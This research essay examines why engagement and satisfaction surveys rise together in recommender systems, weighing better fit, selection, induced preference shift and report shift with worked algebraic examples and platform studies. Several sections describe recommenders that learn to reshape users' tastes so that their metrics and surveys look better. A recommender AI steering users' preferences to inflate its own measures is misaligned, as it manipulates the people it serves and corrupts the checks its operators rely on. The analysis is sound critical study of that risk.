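# Do Recommender Systems Raise Satisfaction by Changing What Users Want?

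## Engagement, satisfaction surveys and four explanations of their link

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items from a large pool to show a particular person, and puts them in order. Recommenders choose posts for the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, pick the next video on YouTube, and suggest songs, films, news stories and things to buy. They use data about the person, the items and the current context, and unlike search engines, they don't need a query.

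Companies train recommender systems mainly on engagement, meaning what a user does with an item or a feed, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching to the end. Many companies also survey users about their satisfaction to check whether the engagement is worth having. Often, a change that raises engagement also raises reported satisfaction. This may be because people are getting more of what they like. A feed that someone looks at for an hour a day might also change what that person likes, or only how they fill in the survey. If it does, the survey is a less independent check than it seems.

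### How a recommender works

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic sequence that most large recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough model then narrows a pool of perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. The system combines those predictions into one score per item, sorts by score, and often reorders the list slightly so that the user doesn't get six clips in a row from the same account. It then records what the user watches, skips or likes, and this record becomes training data for later versions of the model.

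The predictions are quite specific. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description of the company's short-video feed, lists among others how long a person will watch a clip, whether they will keep going after opening one in full screen, and whether they will ask to see less like it. The code that X released in May 2026 for its "For You" feed predicts the probability of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

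score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

The weights given to likes, replies and reports can change which clip ranks first. In an example with invented weights, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. Clip A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Clip B has chances of 5%, 3% and 0.1%, so it scores 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.25. B ranks first, although half as many people would like it and twice as many would report it. If a reply counted 2 instead of 10, A would rank first, with 0.07 to B's 0.01. The people who choose these weights sometimes change them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan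 describes how Facebook gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like in 2018, then cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material.

Recommender systems are built on engagement because it can be measured immediately for every item. A company may care about revenue, or about keeping people happy for years, but it has no good way to trace either back to the choice of a single clip. Engagement data is also plentiful. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to over half a million videos. From records like this, the model estimates how people similar to the user have responded to items similar to the candidate.

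That record shows how people behaved while an earlier version of the recommender was choosing what they saw. Some of those choices are experiments in which platforms mix in unfamiliar kinds of content to find out whether a user is interested. Narayanan notes that this may also lead the user to acquire new interests.

### Looking one step ahead, or many

A recommender's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to show, given the user's history. A myopic policy chooses items for their immediate reward, such as the next click or the next minute of watching. A long-horizon policy chooses items for the total reward over many future steps, so it can accept a smaller reward today for a larger one next month.

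Suppose a viewer would watch a comedy clip with probability 0.6 and a beginner's chess clip with probability 0.3. The comedy clip would leave their habits unchanged, but one in ten people shown the chess clip take up chess and watch fifty extra videos because of it. Counting one point per video watched, the comedy clip is worth 0.6 points and the chess clip is worth 0.3 now plus 5 later, so the myopic policy picks comedy and the long-horizon policy picks chess. The totals would be the same if the second clip created an interest in celebrity feuds instead, because the calculation doesn't include whether the new interest is good for the viewer. Training can therefore end up rewarding influence over the user.

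In 2022 Stray and colleagues described most recommenders in use as myopic. The usual way to optimize over a long horizon is reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its policy toward the sequences of actions that bring the most reward. Stray and colleagues saw promise in this method, for instance in planning a course of lessons that gets harder as the learner improves. They also noted that the horizon may have to be long, since users can take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in the recommender. A myopic policy can change people too, but it doesn't account for that change when it picks the next item.

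### Why platforms also run surveys

Engagement data is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, which led to many misleading thumbnails, and it then switched to watch time. Watch time is also ambiguous, because people keep watching some things that annoy them. Even a like can be unclear. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys and may like the ceremony, the artist or the dress. A YouTube representative quoted by Search Engine Journal said the company was interested in satisfaction because it was trying to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do.

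The surveys come in two main kinds. Item-level surveys are about one piece of content. Facebook has asked whether a post was worth the user's time, and Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey in which viewers in randomly chosen sessions rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. User-level surveys are about the person's overall experience or attitude, whether over the last session, the last week or in general. YouTube has asked people to rate their experience that day and to tick complaints from a list, such as too many clickbait videos. The two kinds can give conflicting results, because someone may enjoy every clip they watch in an evening and still regret spending the evening that way.

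Surveys have a statistical advantage over engagement data, which over-represent heavy users because a small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement. A platform can show its survey to a random sample of users, but those who answer may not be a random sample. Meta weights its responses to correct for sampling and for people who don't answer. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) reports very low engagement with an academic news platform's weekly surveys, despite efforts to keep them short.

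The wording of the response options also affects survey results. Several participants in the industry workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up said it is hard to get people to choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has dealt with this by stretching the top of the scale, with options running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Because survey answers are scarce, companies train models to predict how each user would answer an item-level survey about each item, and add the prediction to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using item-level surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) gives the usual justification, which is that questionnaire answers are sparse but represent satisfaction more accurately than behavior does. That may well be right, but once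 predicted answers feed the ranking, the system is partly optimizing for the survey, so a rise in the same survey is weaker evidence of satisfaction than it would be if no model had been trained on it. Companies more often use user-level surveys to judge a change after making it; two platforms at the workshop used them to evaluate launches or long-term progress.

### What people do, what they say and what is good for them

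Economists call the preferences they infer from behavior revealed preferences. If you pick an apple over a pear, they infer that you prefer apples. Stated preferences are the ones people report when asked. Welfare is what is good for a person, whatever they choose or say. Ranking by engagement uses revealed preferences, and surveys collect stated ones. Companies often hope that one or the other will be a good proxy for welfare.

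Engagement doesn't reliably show what users want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a bowl of potato chips at a party as its main example. A guest who has eaten nearly all the chips may have loved them, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl somewhere else. A host who goes only by the number of chips eaten can't tell which, and may make things worse by refilling the bowl to be kind.

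Their model splits the user into an impulsive side and a reflective one, and treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective side still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the item appeals to the impulsive side, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item without deciding anything. Each item also uses up time that the user could have spent elsewhere, worth *W*. If *p* is zero, longer sessions mean a higher *q*, and the platform can safely read happiness off session length. With *p* above zero, sessions can also lengthen because *p* has gone up. The items that a user consumes after the reflective side has had enough bring it no value and still cost *W* apiece. So the same rise in engagement can go with a gain in welfare or a loss, depending on what kind of content produced it. (Salad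 is the authors' example of a bowl the host can safely refill.)

In this model, the user's preferences stay the same throughout the session, but the user still consumes too much. A good survey ought to catch that, because the user could report regret on reflection. Surveys have more difficulty when preferences change.

Stated preferences also have weaknesses. People give answers they expect others to approve of, and small changes in context can shift the results. Welfare is even harder to measure. Psychologists measure part of it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent", but Stray and colleagues found little consensus on how to define well-being and counted long-term well-being among the open problems for recommenders. A high satisfaction rating for an app is at best indirect evidence of its users' welfare.

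### One viewer, four explanations

A hypothetical viewer watches 600 short clips in January and rates the service 5 out of 10. In February she watches 750 clips and gives it a 6. By April she is watching 1,100 clips a month and gives it an 8. The company sees her viewing and her rating rise together, and researchers have measured the same kind of link across many users. Why did both rise?

The feed may now fit her preferences better. She has enjoyed videos about restoring old furniture for years, but in January the system had too little data to detect this. Now it shows her plenty of them. Her preferences haven't changed, and engagement and reported satisfaction both rise because the feed matches them better. If this explanation is right, reported satisfaction is a useful check on engagement, at least as far as her own wants are concerned.

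Selection would also produce the same two lines. Satisfied people use a service more, stay longer and answer surveys more often. Perhaps the viewer had a miserable January for reasons unrelated to the app, and as her mood improved she watched more and gave higher ratings. Perhaps she dismisses the survey whenever she is irritated. Across many users, the average rating can rise simply because unhappy people leave. If five people rate a service 2 out of 5 and five rate it 4, the average is 3. If three of the unhappy ones leave, it rises to about 3.4, though nobody who stayed is any happier. To the extent that selection explains the link between engagement and satisfaction, the link gives the company little evidence about whether its feed is any good.

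Another explanation is preference shift, a change in what she wants. In January she had no interest in celebrity feuds. The feed showed her some, she got to know the characters, and by April she looks forward to the next installment. She sincerely rates the service an 8. If the recommender caused the change, the shift is induced; tastes also change because of friends, age or a new job. An induced shift isn't necessarily bad, since someone might come to love jazz through a playlist. The survey accurately measures how well the feed serves her present wants, but the feed helped form those wants, so we can't tell from a high score whether the change was good.

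The last possibility, report shift, is that only her answers have changed. She wants what she wanted in January, and the feed suits her about as well as it did then. She may have stopped expecting much from it, so she now gives an ordinary evening an 8, or she may have fallen into the habit of tapping a high number to dismiss the survey. Either way, the higher rating is not evidence of improvement, so a company can't use it to justify the extra 500 clips a month.

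All four can operate at once, and one can strengthen another. Better fit brings the viewer back more often, which gives the feed more time to shift her tastes, and the people whose tastes don't shift may be the ones who leave. A rise in both her viewing and her ratings isn't enough to tell these effects apart. A randomized experiment helps with selection. If the company assigns people by chance to an old ranking or a new one, the two groups start out alike on average, though selection can return if one version drives more unhappy people away or changes who answers the survey. The experiment doesn't rule out better fit, preference shift or report shift, any of which could lead the group with the new ranking to watch more and give higher ratings.

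## How closely engagement tracks what users report

Engagement and reported satisfaction can go together in several ways. A person may give higher ratings to the videos they watch for longer, people who use a service more may be happier with it overall, or a change to the ranking may raise both measures. Any one of these can hold without the others. Suppose a light user watches 20 clips a day and rates them 4 out of 5 on average, while a heavy user watches 200 and gives an average of 3. Both rate the clips they finish a point higher than the clips they skip. Engagement goes with higher ratings for each person, but the heavy user is less satisfied than the light user. A new ranking could still raise viewing and ratings for both.

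The usual measure of such a link is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation.

### From one item to the next

In January 2026, Meta reported how often its earlier rules of thumb for guessing people's interests on Facebook Reels had agreed with what viewers said. When the rules marked a video as a match for someone's interests, the viewer agreed 48.3% of the time (the rules' precision). The rules identified 45.4% of the videos that viewers called a match, and classified 59.5% of all videos correctly.

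Those figures imply that viewers called about 39% of the surveyed videos a match. Marking videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, and the rules improved on that by only nine points. Guessing "no match" every time would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules. The correlation between the rules' guesses and the viewers' answers works out to about 0.14.

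Meta doesn't say what the rules were, but engagement data can predict survey answers better than they did. The model that replaced them takes the main ranking system's existing predictions, such as how likely a viewer is to like or share a video, adds some new features, and learns from survey answers how to combine them all. Precision rose to 63.2%, and the implied correlation to about 0.41. So the engagement predictions probably already contained a good deal of information about what viewers say they like, but Meta needed the survey answers to extract it.

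Other platforms may do less well. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, though its models could use data about the content and the user as well as engagement. Several platforms said the same model worked better on some kinds of content than on others, and gave cats and politics as the example.

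In a larger study, *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) at Meta surveyed users of a video feed in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked users whether a video was worth their time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like it. Each question drew between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers. The survey appeared at random after videos people had watched or skipped, so the answers weren't limited to videos they liked enough to finish.

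The researchers calculated the mutual information between each engagement signal and answers to the question about returning. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. Every value was below 0.15, which the researchers took as a sign of substantial independence.

I would be wrong to read that as "no correlation", but the number does invite the mistake.

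That bound is consistent with a moderate link. Mutual information of 0.15 between two quantities with bell-shaped distributions corresponds to a correlation between 0.4 and 0.5, depending on the units. Mutual information is also low when an action is rare. If people like 2% of the videos they see, the mutual information between likes and any survey answer will be below 0.15 however closely the two agree.

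*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (January 2026) provides similar evidence. The researchers asked viewers on a video platform "Are you satisfied with this video?", compared the answers with what the viewers did afterwards, and found enough agreement to use the answers as training data.

Across all the items a platform could show, engagement and reported satisfaction are probably somewhat more strongly correlated than in these figures. People tap survey answers quickly, and careless answers weaken the correlation. The surveys also cover only items the ranking had already chosen, so items with the lowest predicted engagement are mostly missing. On the other hand, the figures pool answers from many people, so part of the correlation may come from differences between people rather than between videos.

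For some content, higher engagement goes with worse reports from users. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2018 post in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. They also cite a 2020 internal Facebook analysis of the posts that reached the most people. Users rated those posts good for the world less often than the average post, and bad for the world more often.

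### From one person to the next

There is much less public evidence on whether people who use a service more are also more satisfied with it. The closest evidence comes from Bakhshi and colleagues, who built models to predict whether a user would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal amount. The basic model used the past 28 days of activity, the same day's activity, the content and some facts about the user, and was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the user's answer about whether a video was worth their time left the accuracy at 78.0%. Adding the answer about interests raised it to 78.2%, which was not a statistically significant gain.

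Once the company knew how much someone used the app, a single answer about the value of a video added almost nothing to its prediction of whether they would return the next day. Satisfied people may still be more likely to return. If they had already been watching more over the previous month, the basic model would have accounted for that through their activity.

The question about returning did raise accuracy, to 83.0%. That isn't very surprising, since it asks people to predict the same behavior the model predicts. It also doesn't quite measure satisfaction, because people can expect to come back for videos they don't think are worth their time.

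Some people may use recommendations heavily and suffer for it. Khan, Knijnenburg and Dixon interviewed six users with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and proposed that personalized recommendations make it harder for such users to regulate their behavior, which harms their relationships. Six interviews are too few to establish a correlation, but they suggest that an average over all users could hide groups for whom more engagement goes with a worse experience.

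### When a platform changes its ranking

The clearest case of engagement and reported satisfaction rising together is the new Facebook Reels model. Meta tested it on more than 10 million users in an A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions of a product. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta had trained the model on answers to the same kind of survey, so some improvement in the ratings was to be expected. The rise in engagement is more informative, because showing people more of what they said they liked could easily have reduced it.

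Bakhshi and colleagues ran a similar test for 14 days. They trained a model to predict answers to the question about returning, then moved videos up the ranking if the predicted answer was strongly positive and down if it was negative. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or about three extra sessions per 10,000. Likes rose slightly and skips fell slightly. Complaints changed more, with negative feedback falling by about 1.5% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. (The paper calls these changes both percentages and percentage points, but a count such as sessions can only change by a percentage.) The published results don't include survey answers from the test, so the drop in complaints has to serve as a proxy for higher satisfaction.

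Both tests concern reactions to individual videos. Satisfaction with a whole service is much harder to change. In 2018, around the time it gave reshares so much weight, Facebook overhauled its feed to favor what it called meaningful social interactions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a test that kept some users on the old ranking showed that the new one increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. They cite no engagement figure from the same test. An internal document from 2019 describes the effects of such large changes on survey answers as statistically insignificant or barely significant, whether Facebook asked about satisfaction with the feed, its relevance or whether it showed the people who mattered to the user. A 2020 document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

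Null results like these are weak evidence that satisfaction stayed the same. Suppose 30% of users gave the top rating before a change, and the change raises that share by 0.5%, to 30.15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold, a company would need about 1.5 million answers in each group. Even if the 0.5% were a rise of half a percentage point, to 30.5%, it would need about 130,000 in each group. Most experiments would therefore miss a small gain or loss in satisfaction.

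How long a company measures engagement can also matter. When YouTube reduced the ranking of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Facebook removed some quality safeguards from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. Neither result includes a satisfaction survey, but a change that looks like a trade-off between engagement and quality in a two-week test may later look like a gain in both.

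### Mosseri's claim about chronological feeds

Removing engagement ranking altogether is a much bigger change. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when users switch to a chronological feed, and that satisfaction scores also drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He said this happens because companies, brands and publishers post so often that they swamp everyone else.

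Mosseri had an interest in the answer, because Instagram makes its money from advertising and Australia was consulting on a law that would require platforms to let users turn ranking off. *Australia's proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that he still opposed parts of the plan in late October. Parliament voted for the legal framework on November 25 (GeekRadar, *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands*, 2026). Meta doesn't appear to have published the data behind Mosseri's figures.

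Other evidence supports Mosseri's claim about engagement, though the falls are mostly smaller. In 2018, Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed. After ten days they were spending 3% less time on Facebook, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 experiments, time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. On Twitter, people in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The only evidence that satisfaction fell is Mosseri's statement.

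The claim is still plausible. A feed full of brand posts would be both less engaging and less enjoyable, and ranking would deserve some credit for avoiding it. Constantin replies that brands post so much partly because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. Also, people who switch to a chronological feed have often spent years on a ranked one, and if that has shaped their tastes, the new feed would disappoint them for that reason too. A fall in satisfaction after the switch could therefore come from the brand posts or from the changed tastes.

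### An independent test on Twitter

Researchers outside the platforms have compared ranked and chronological feeds directly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed participants both sets in a random order and asked about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

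Participants rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher than the chronological ones. A standard deviation measures how widely answers typically spread around their average. The difference is very small. If you picked one tweet from each feed at random, the participant would prefer the ranked one roughly 52 times in 100. For political tweets, participants rated the ranked ones 0.18 SD lower than the chronological ones, and the ranked ones were also much angrier, which may be part of the reason.

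Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, and the chronological group saw over a third fewer posts. This large difference in use came with only a tiny difference in what people said they wanted, and on politics the two differences went in opposite directions.

Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other political side, and nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want would have changed the feed considerably, but not everyone would call every change an improvement.

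The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they had to judge every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past. The audit also measured only one platform's ranking, over about two weeks. The algorithm had partly shaped the chronological feed too, since people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. If this made the two feeds more alike, the comparison would understate the effect of ranking, whether good or bad.

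### The question changes the answer

Milli and colleagues asked what people wanted to see. The results might have been different if they had asked whether each tweet was interesting or worth the time. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" For example, someone can enjoy a cruel joke and still think it is bad for the world. They had also often found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry.

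People can answer similar-sounding questions differently. In the Meta study, people's answers about returning for more had a correlation of 0.63 with their answers about whether videos were worth their time. (The published version gives a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.65. The preprint gave 0.71 to 0.75, which doesn't contain the 0.63 estimate.) That is a fairly strong link, but it leaves about 60% of the variation unaccounted for. The link also varies by subject. For videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself projects, answers about returning were more closely correlated with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interest (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, they were more closely correlated with interest (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51). People seem to return to celebrity videos because they are interested, whether or not they think the time was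 well spent.

A platform can get a stronger or weaker correlation by choosing its survey question. Several platforms at the workshop had tried different wordings to find ones that agreed with their existing measures of quality, and former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because it correlated with measures of misinformation. Platforms also reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, while others did not. Looking for a question that predicts something useful is not improper, but if a company tries ten questions and keeps the one that best predicts whether people come back, the agreement between its survey and its engagement figures is partly a result of that choice.

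### How much there is to explain

Selecting items for engagement can raise satisfaction even when the two are only weakly correlated across items. Suppose predicted engagement has a correlation of 0.2 with the satisfaction users would report with each candidate item, and the feed shows only the top 1% by predicted engagement. Those items average 2.67 SD above the mean in predicted engagement. If the relationship is linear, they will average 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 SD above the mean in reported satisfaction. That would be a substantial improvement over a random selection, even though predicted engagement accounts for only 4% of the variation in users' answers.

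Milli and colleagues found a difference about a ninth of that size. Their comparison was harder, because a chronological feed already comes from accounts that the user chose to follow. The straight line may also bend at the top, as it seems to have for Facebook's most widely seen posts. Still, the correlation across items is fairly clearly positive and somewhere between weak and moderate. Improvements to ranking often raise engagement and ratings of individual items together, usually by a few percent or less, while ratings of the whole service barely change.

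Recommendations that fit users' existing preferences better could produce gains of that size without changing what they want. This is especially plausible in a 14-day test, since users can take months to adapt to a new recommender. A slow shift in preferences would be easier to see in groups that platforms have kept on different rankings for months or years, but the published results from those groups are mostly about engagement, with very little on satisfaction.

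## How changed preferences can raise both measures

A feed can raise both engagement and reported satisfaction by shifting people's tastes toward what it shows them. Simple algebra distinguishes this from serving their existing tastes better.

### One set of preferences behind both measures

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a common formula for an item's value to a user. A list of numbers, x, describes the item's features. A list of the same length, u, gives the user's preferences, meaning how much the user cares about each feature. The item's value is the inner product x·u, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

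Suppose the only videos are documentaries and clips, and someone's preferences are (0.6, 0.4). A documentary, (1, 0), is worth 0.6 to them and a clip, (0, 1), is worth 0.4. The formula also works for a whole feed if x lists the share of each kind of video. A feed split evenly between the two, (0.5, 0.5), is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50.

In this model, preferences can change over time. Whether someone keeps watching this evening and how they answer a survey afterwards both depend on their preferences this evening, not on what they would have wanted if they had never used the app. Carroll and colleagues note that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well on engagement, as long as the user stayed engaged. An ordinary satisfaction survey has the same weakness, because users answer it according to their changed preferences.

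### Splitting a gain into fit and shift

Let x₀ and u₀ be the feed and the preferences a person would have without the recommender, and let xπ and uπ be the feed and the preferences they have with it. (π is the usual symbol for a policy.) The recommender's effect on value is xπ·uπ − x₀·u₀. Subtracting xπ·u₀ and adding it back splits this into two parts:

xπ·uπ − x₀·u₀ = (xπ − x₀)·u₀ + xπ·(uπ − u₀)

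The term (xπ − x₀)·u₀ measures fit, or how much better the new feed is by the preferences the person would have had anyway. The term xπ·(uπ − u₀) measures shift, or how much more the new feed is worth to the person because their preferences have changed.

The person with preferences (0.6, 0.4) now gets one of two new feeds instead of the even one. Feed A is nearly all documentaries and doesn't change their preferences. Feed B is nearly all clips, and after some months their preferences have moved to (0.4, 0.6).

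| | Mix (documentaries, clips) | Preferences afterwards | Value by current preferences | Value by original preferences | Fit | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even feed | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Feed A | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.58 | 0.58 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Feed B | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.08 | +0.16 |

Feeds A and B both raise value from 0.50 to 0.58. If engagement and survey answers both follow value, a company that tests each against the even feed will see the same improvement. In A, the whole gain of 0.08 comes from better fit. In B, the feed is 0.08 worse by the person's original preferences, but the shift in those preferences adds 0.16.

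The company could also test the feeds against each other, but the result would depend on who took part. People who have been on feed B for months would value A at 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, and people who have been on A would value B at 0.42 too. Each group would seem to confirm that the feed it was already using is better.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe this kind of trap in general terms in *Performative Prediction*. They study predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a system that predicts someone will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. They call a model performatively stable if it looks optimal on the data that its own use produces. Such a model can still be worse than another model the company could have deployed, and the company's data won't reveal this.

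They also split a model's error much as the formula above splits value. The error after deployment equals the model's error on the old data plus the change in error caused by the change in the data. A company can reduce the old-data error by learning what people are like, or reduce the total by steering people toward behavior that suits the model. *Performative Power* (2022) draws the same distinction and notes that it applies to optimization objectives in general. Both works call the split a tautology. Like the split into fit and shift, it is true whatever the numbers are, so it doesn't show how much steering happens.

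Real cases would rarely be as simple as A or B. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) models users whose preferences move toward a recommended item in proportion to how much they like it, and away from it if they don't. Under such a rule, feed A would strengthen the taste for documentaries. If it moved preferences to (0.8, 0.2), the feed would be worth 0.74, and the gain of 0.24 would be 0.08 fit plus 0.16 shift. A shift can also lower a feed's value. If months of clips bored the person and moved their preferences to (0.8, 0.2), feed B would be worth only 0.26. But a company that keeps changes that raise its metrics would drop that version of B and keep the version that made people like clips.

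The size of each part also depends on which preferences are used to measure it. The formula above values the change of feed using the original preferences. An equally valid version uses the new ones: (xπ − x₀)·uπ + x₀·(uπ − u₀). For feed B this gives 0.08 for fit and 0 for shift, because the even feed is worth 0.50 under either set of preferences. By their new tastes, the person on feed B is getting more of what they like. Economists have a similar problem when they compare living standards across years in which tastes changed. Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, find that standard measures of real consumption are unreliable guides to welfare in such periods. Using the original preferences makes sense for checking whether the recommender met wants that it didn't create, but it doesn't settle whether the new wants are worse.

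Including report shift and selection requires two additions to the model. The first is a term r for how generously a person answers, so that a survey answer equals x·u + r. A rise in r increases reported satisfaction but not watching, so report shift alone can't raise both measures. The second is averaging over people, which allows for selection because the company's second average may not include the same people as its first.

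### Correlations that need no shift

Most correlations that platforms have measured are across items, with people giving higher ratings to the videos they like, share or finish. This can happen without any change in preferences. The person with preferences (0.6, 0.4) will tend to watch documentaries for longer and rate them higher, since both responses depend on current preferences. After months on feed B, the same person will watch clips for longer and rate those higher. The correlation could be equally strong at both times, so we can't tell from its strength whether the person's preferences changed in between.

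Preference shift may therefore explain a narrower result, a gain in both measures over time. It also affects whether the survey is an independent check on the feed. The survey is one under feed A but not under feed B.

The argument also doesn't show that shifts of this kind are common or large. The move from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) is an assumption. If real feeds moved preferences a tenth as far, feed B would be worth 0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.436, well below the even feed's 0.50, and the company would probably notice. In this example, feed B beats the even feed only if the shift is large enough to make up for feed B's worse initial fit.

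### Reading a positive correlation as good news

Kleinberg and colleagues propose using surveys to find out whether a platform is serving potato chips or salad. Their model has a chance *q* that the user's reflective side wants another item, a chance *p* that an item hooks the impulsive side, and a time cost *W* per item. Let *v* be the average value of an item to the reflective side while it still wants more. For anyone who chooses to use the platform, the expected length of a session and its expected value to the user are:

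length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the part with *q* covers the items the reflective side wanted, and the part with *p* alone covers the extra items the user watched because they were hooked.

With *v* = 3, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0, sessions last 2 items on average and are worth 4. If the platform finds content that interests the user's reflective side for longer, and *q* rises to 0.6, sessions lengthen to 2.5 items and are worth 5. If it instead finds content that is harder to put down, and *p* rises to one third, sessions also lengthen to 2.5 items but are worth only 3.5. At *p* = 0.8, sessions last 6 items and their value is zero. Beyond that point the user does better by staying away, so engagement rises with *p* up to 0.8 and then drops to zero.

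A platform can tell the two changes apart with a survey, because the user would report 5 after one and 3.5 after the other. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform check how engagement correlates with survey results. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform may need to rely less on engagement. If the two rise together, the platform might assume that engagement aligns fairly well with what is good for users, and make full use of its behavioral data.

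This inference is reasonable if *v* stays the same, but a preference shift changes *v*. Suppose content that is hard to put down also gives the user a taste for it, so that *v* rises from 3 to 4 while *p* rises from 0 to one third. Sessions lengthen from 2 items to 2.5, and the user sincerely reports a value of 5.5, up from 4. Because session length and reported value rise together, the platform concludes that the longer sessions are better for the user. By the user's original preferences, however, the sessions are now worth 3.5, down from 4. The reported gain of 1.5 therefore combines a loss of 0.5 in fit with a gain of 2 from the preference shift.

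Their finer test, which checks whether people get more value out of longer sessions, has the same weakness. When *p* and *q* are equal, about half the items in a long session are ones the reflective side wanted. One more item therefore adds *v*/2 on average and subtracts *W*, so longer sessions are better only if *v* is more than twice *W*. With *W* = 1, a rise in *v* from 1.8 to 2.2 would reverse the result, and the test would classify the same videos as salad instead of junk food.

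Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat users as static and leave habit formation to future work. They note that models of addiction, unlike theirs, include how past consumption changes what a person will enjoy later. Assuming fixed preferences is a sensible simplification for one evening's viewing, and later work has often done the same. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, also divides the user into two parts and assumes fixed interests within a session, though the same person can want different things in different sessions. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) finds that a recommender can give users much more value with very little loss of engagement, but lists changing preferences as an extension of its model. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which uses data from Netflix, estimates effects on engagement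 but does not make precise claims about welfare, because mechanisms with different implications for welfare could explain the same choices.

If satisfaction reported in surveys falls while engagement rises, that probably still indicates a problem, even if the feed has also shifted some users' tastes toward what it recommends. A rise in both is harder to interpret, because changed preferences could also produce it.

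### Predictions that separate the explanations

Whether a gain comes from better fit, selection, preference shift or report shift should affect how fast it appears, what remains of it when people lose the feed, and what people who never had the feed think of it. The table is for an experiment in which a company assigns people to the feed at random and later moves everyone to the same ordinary feed.

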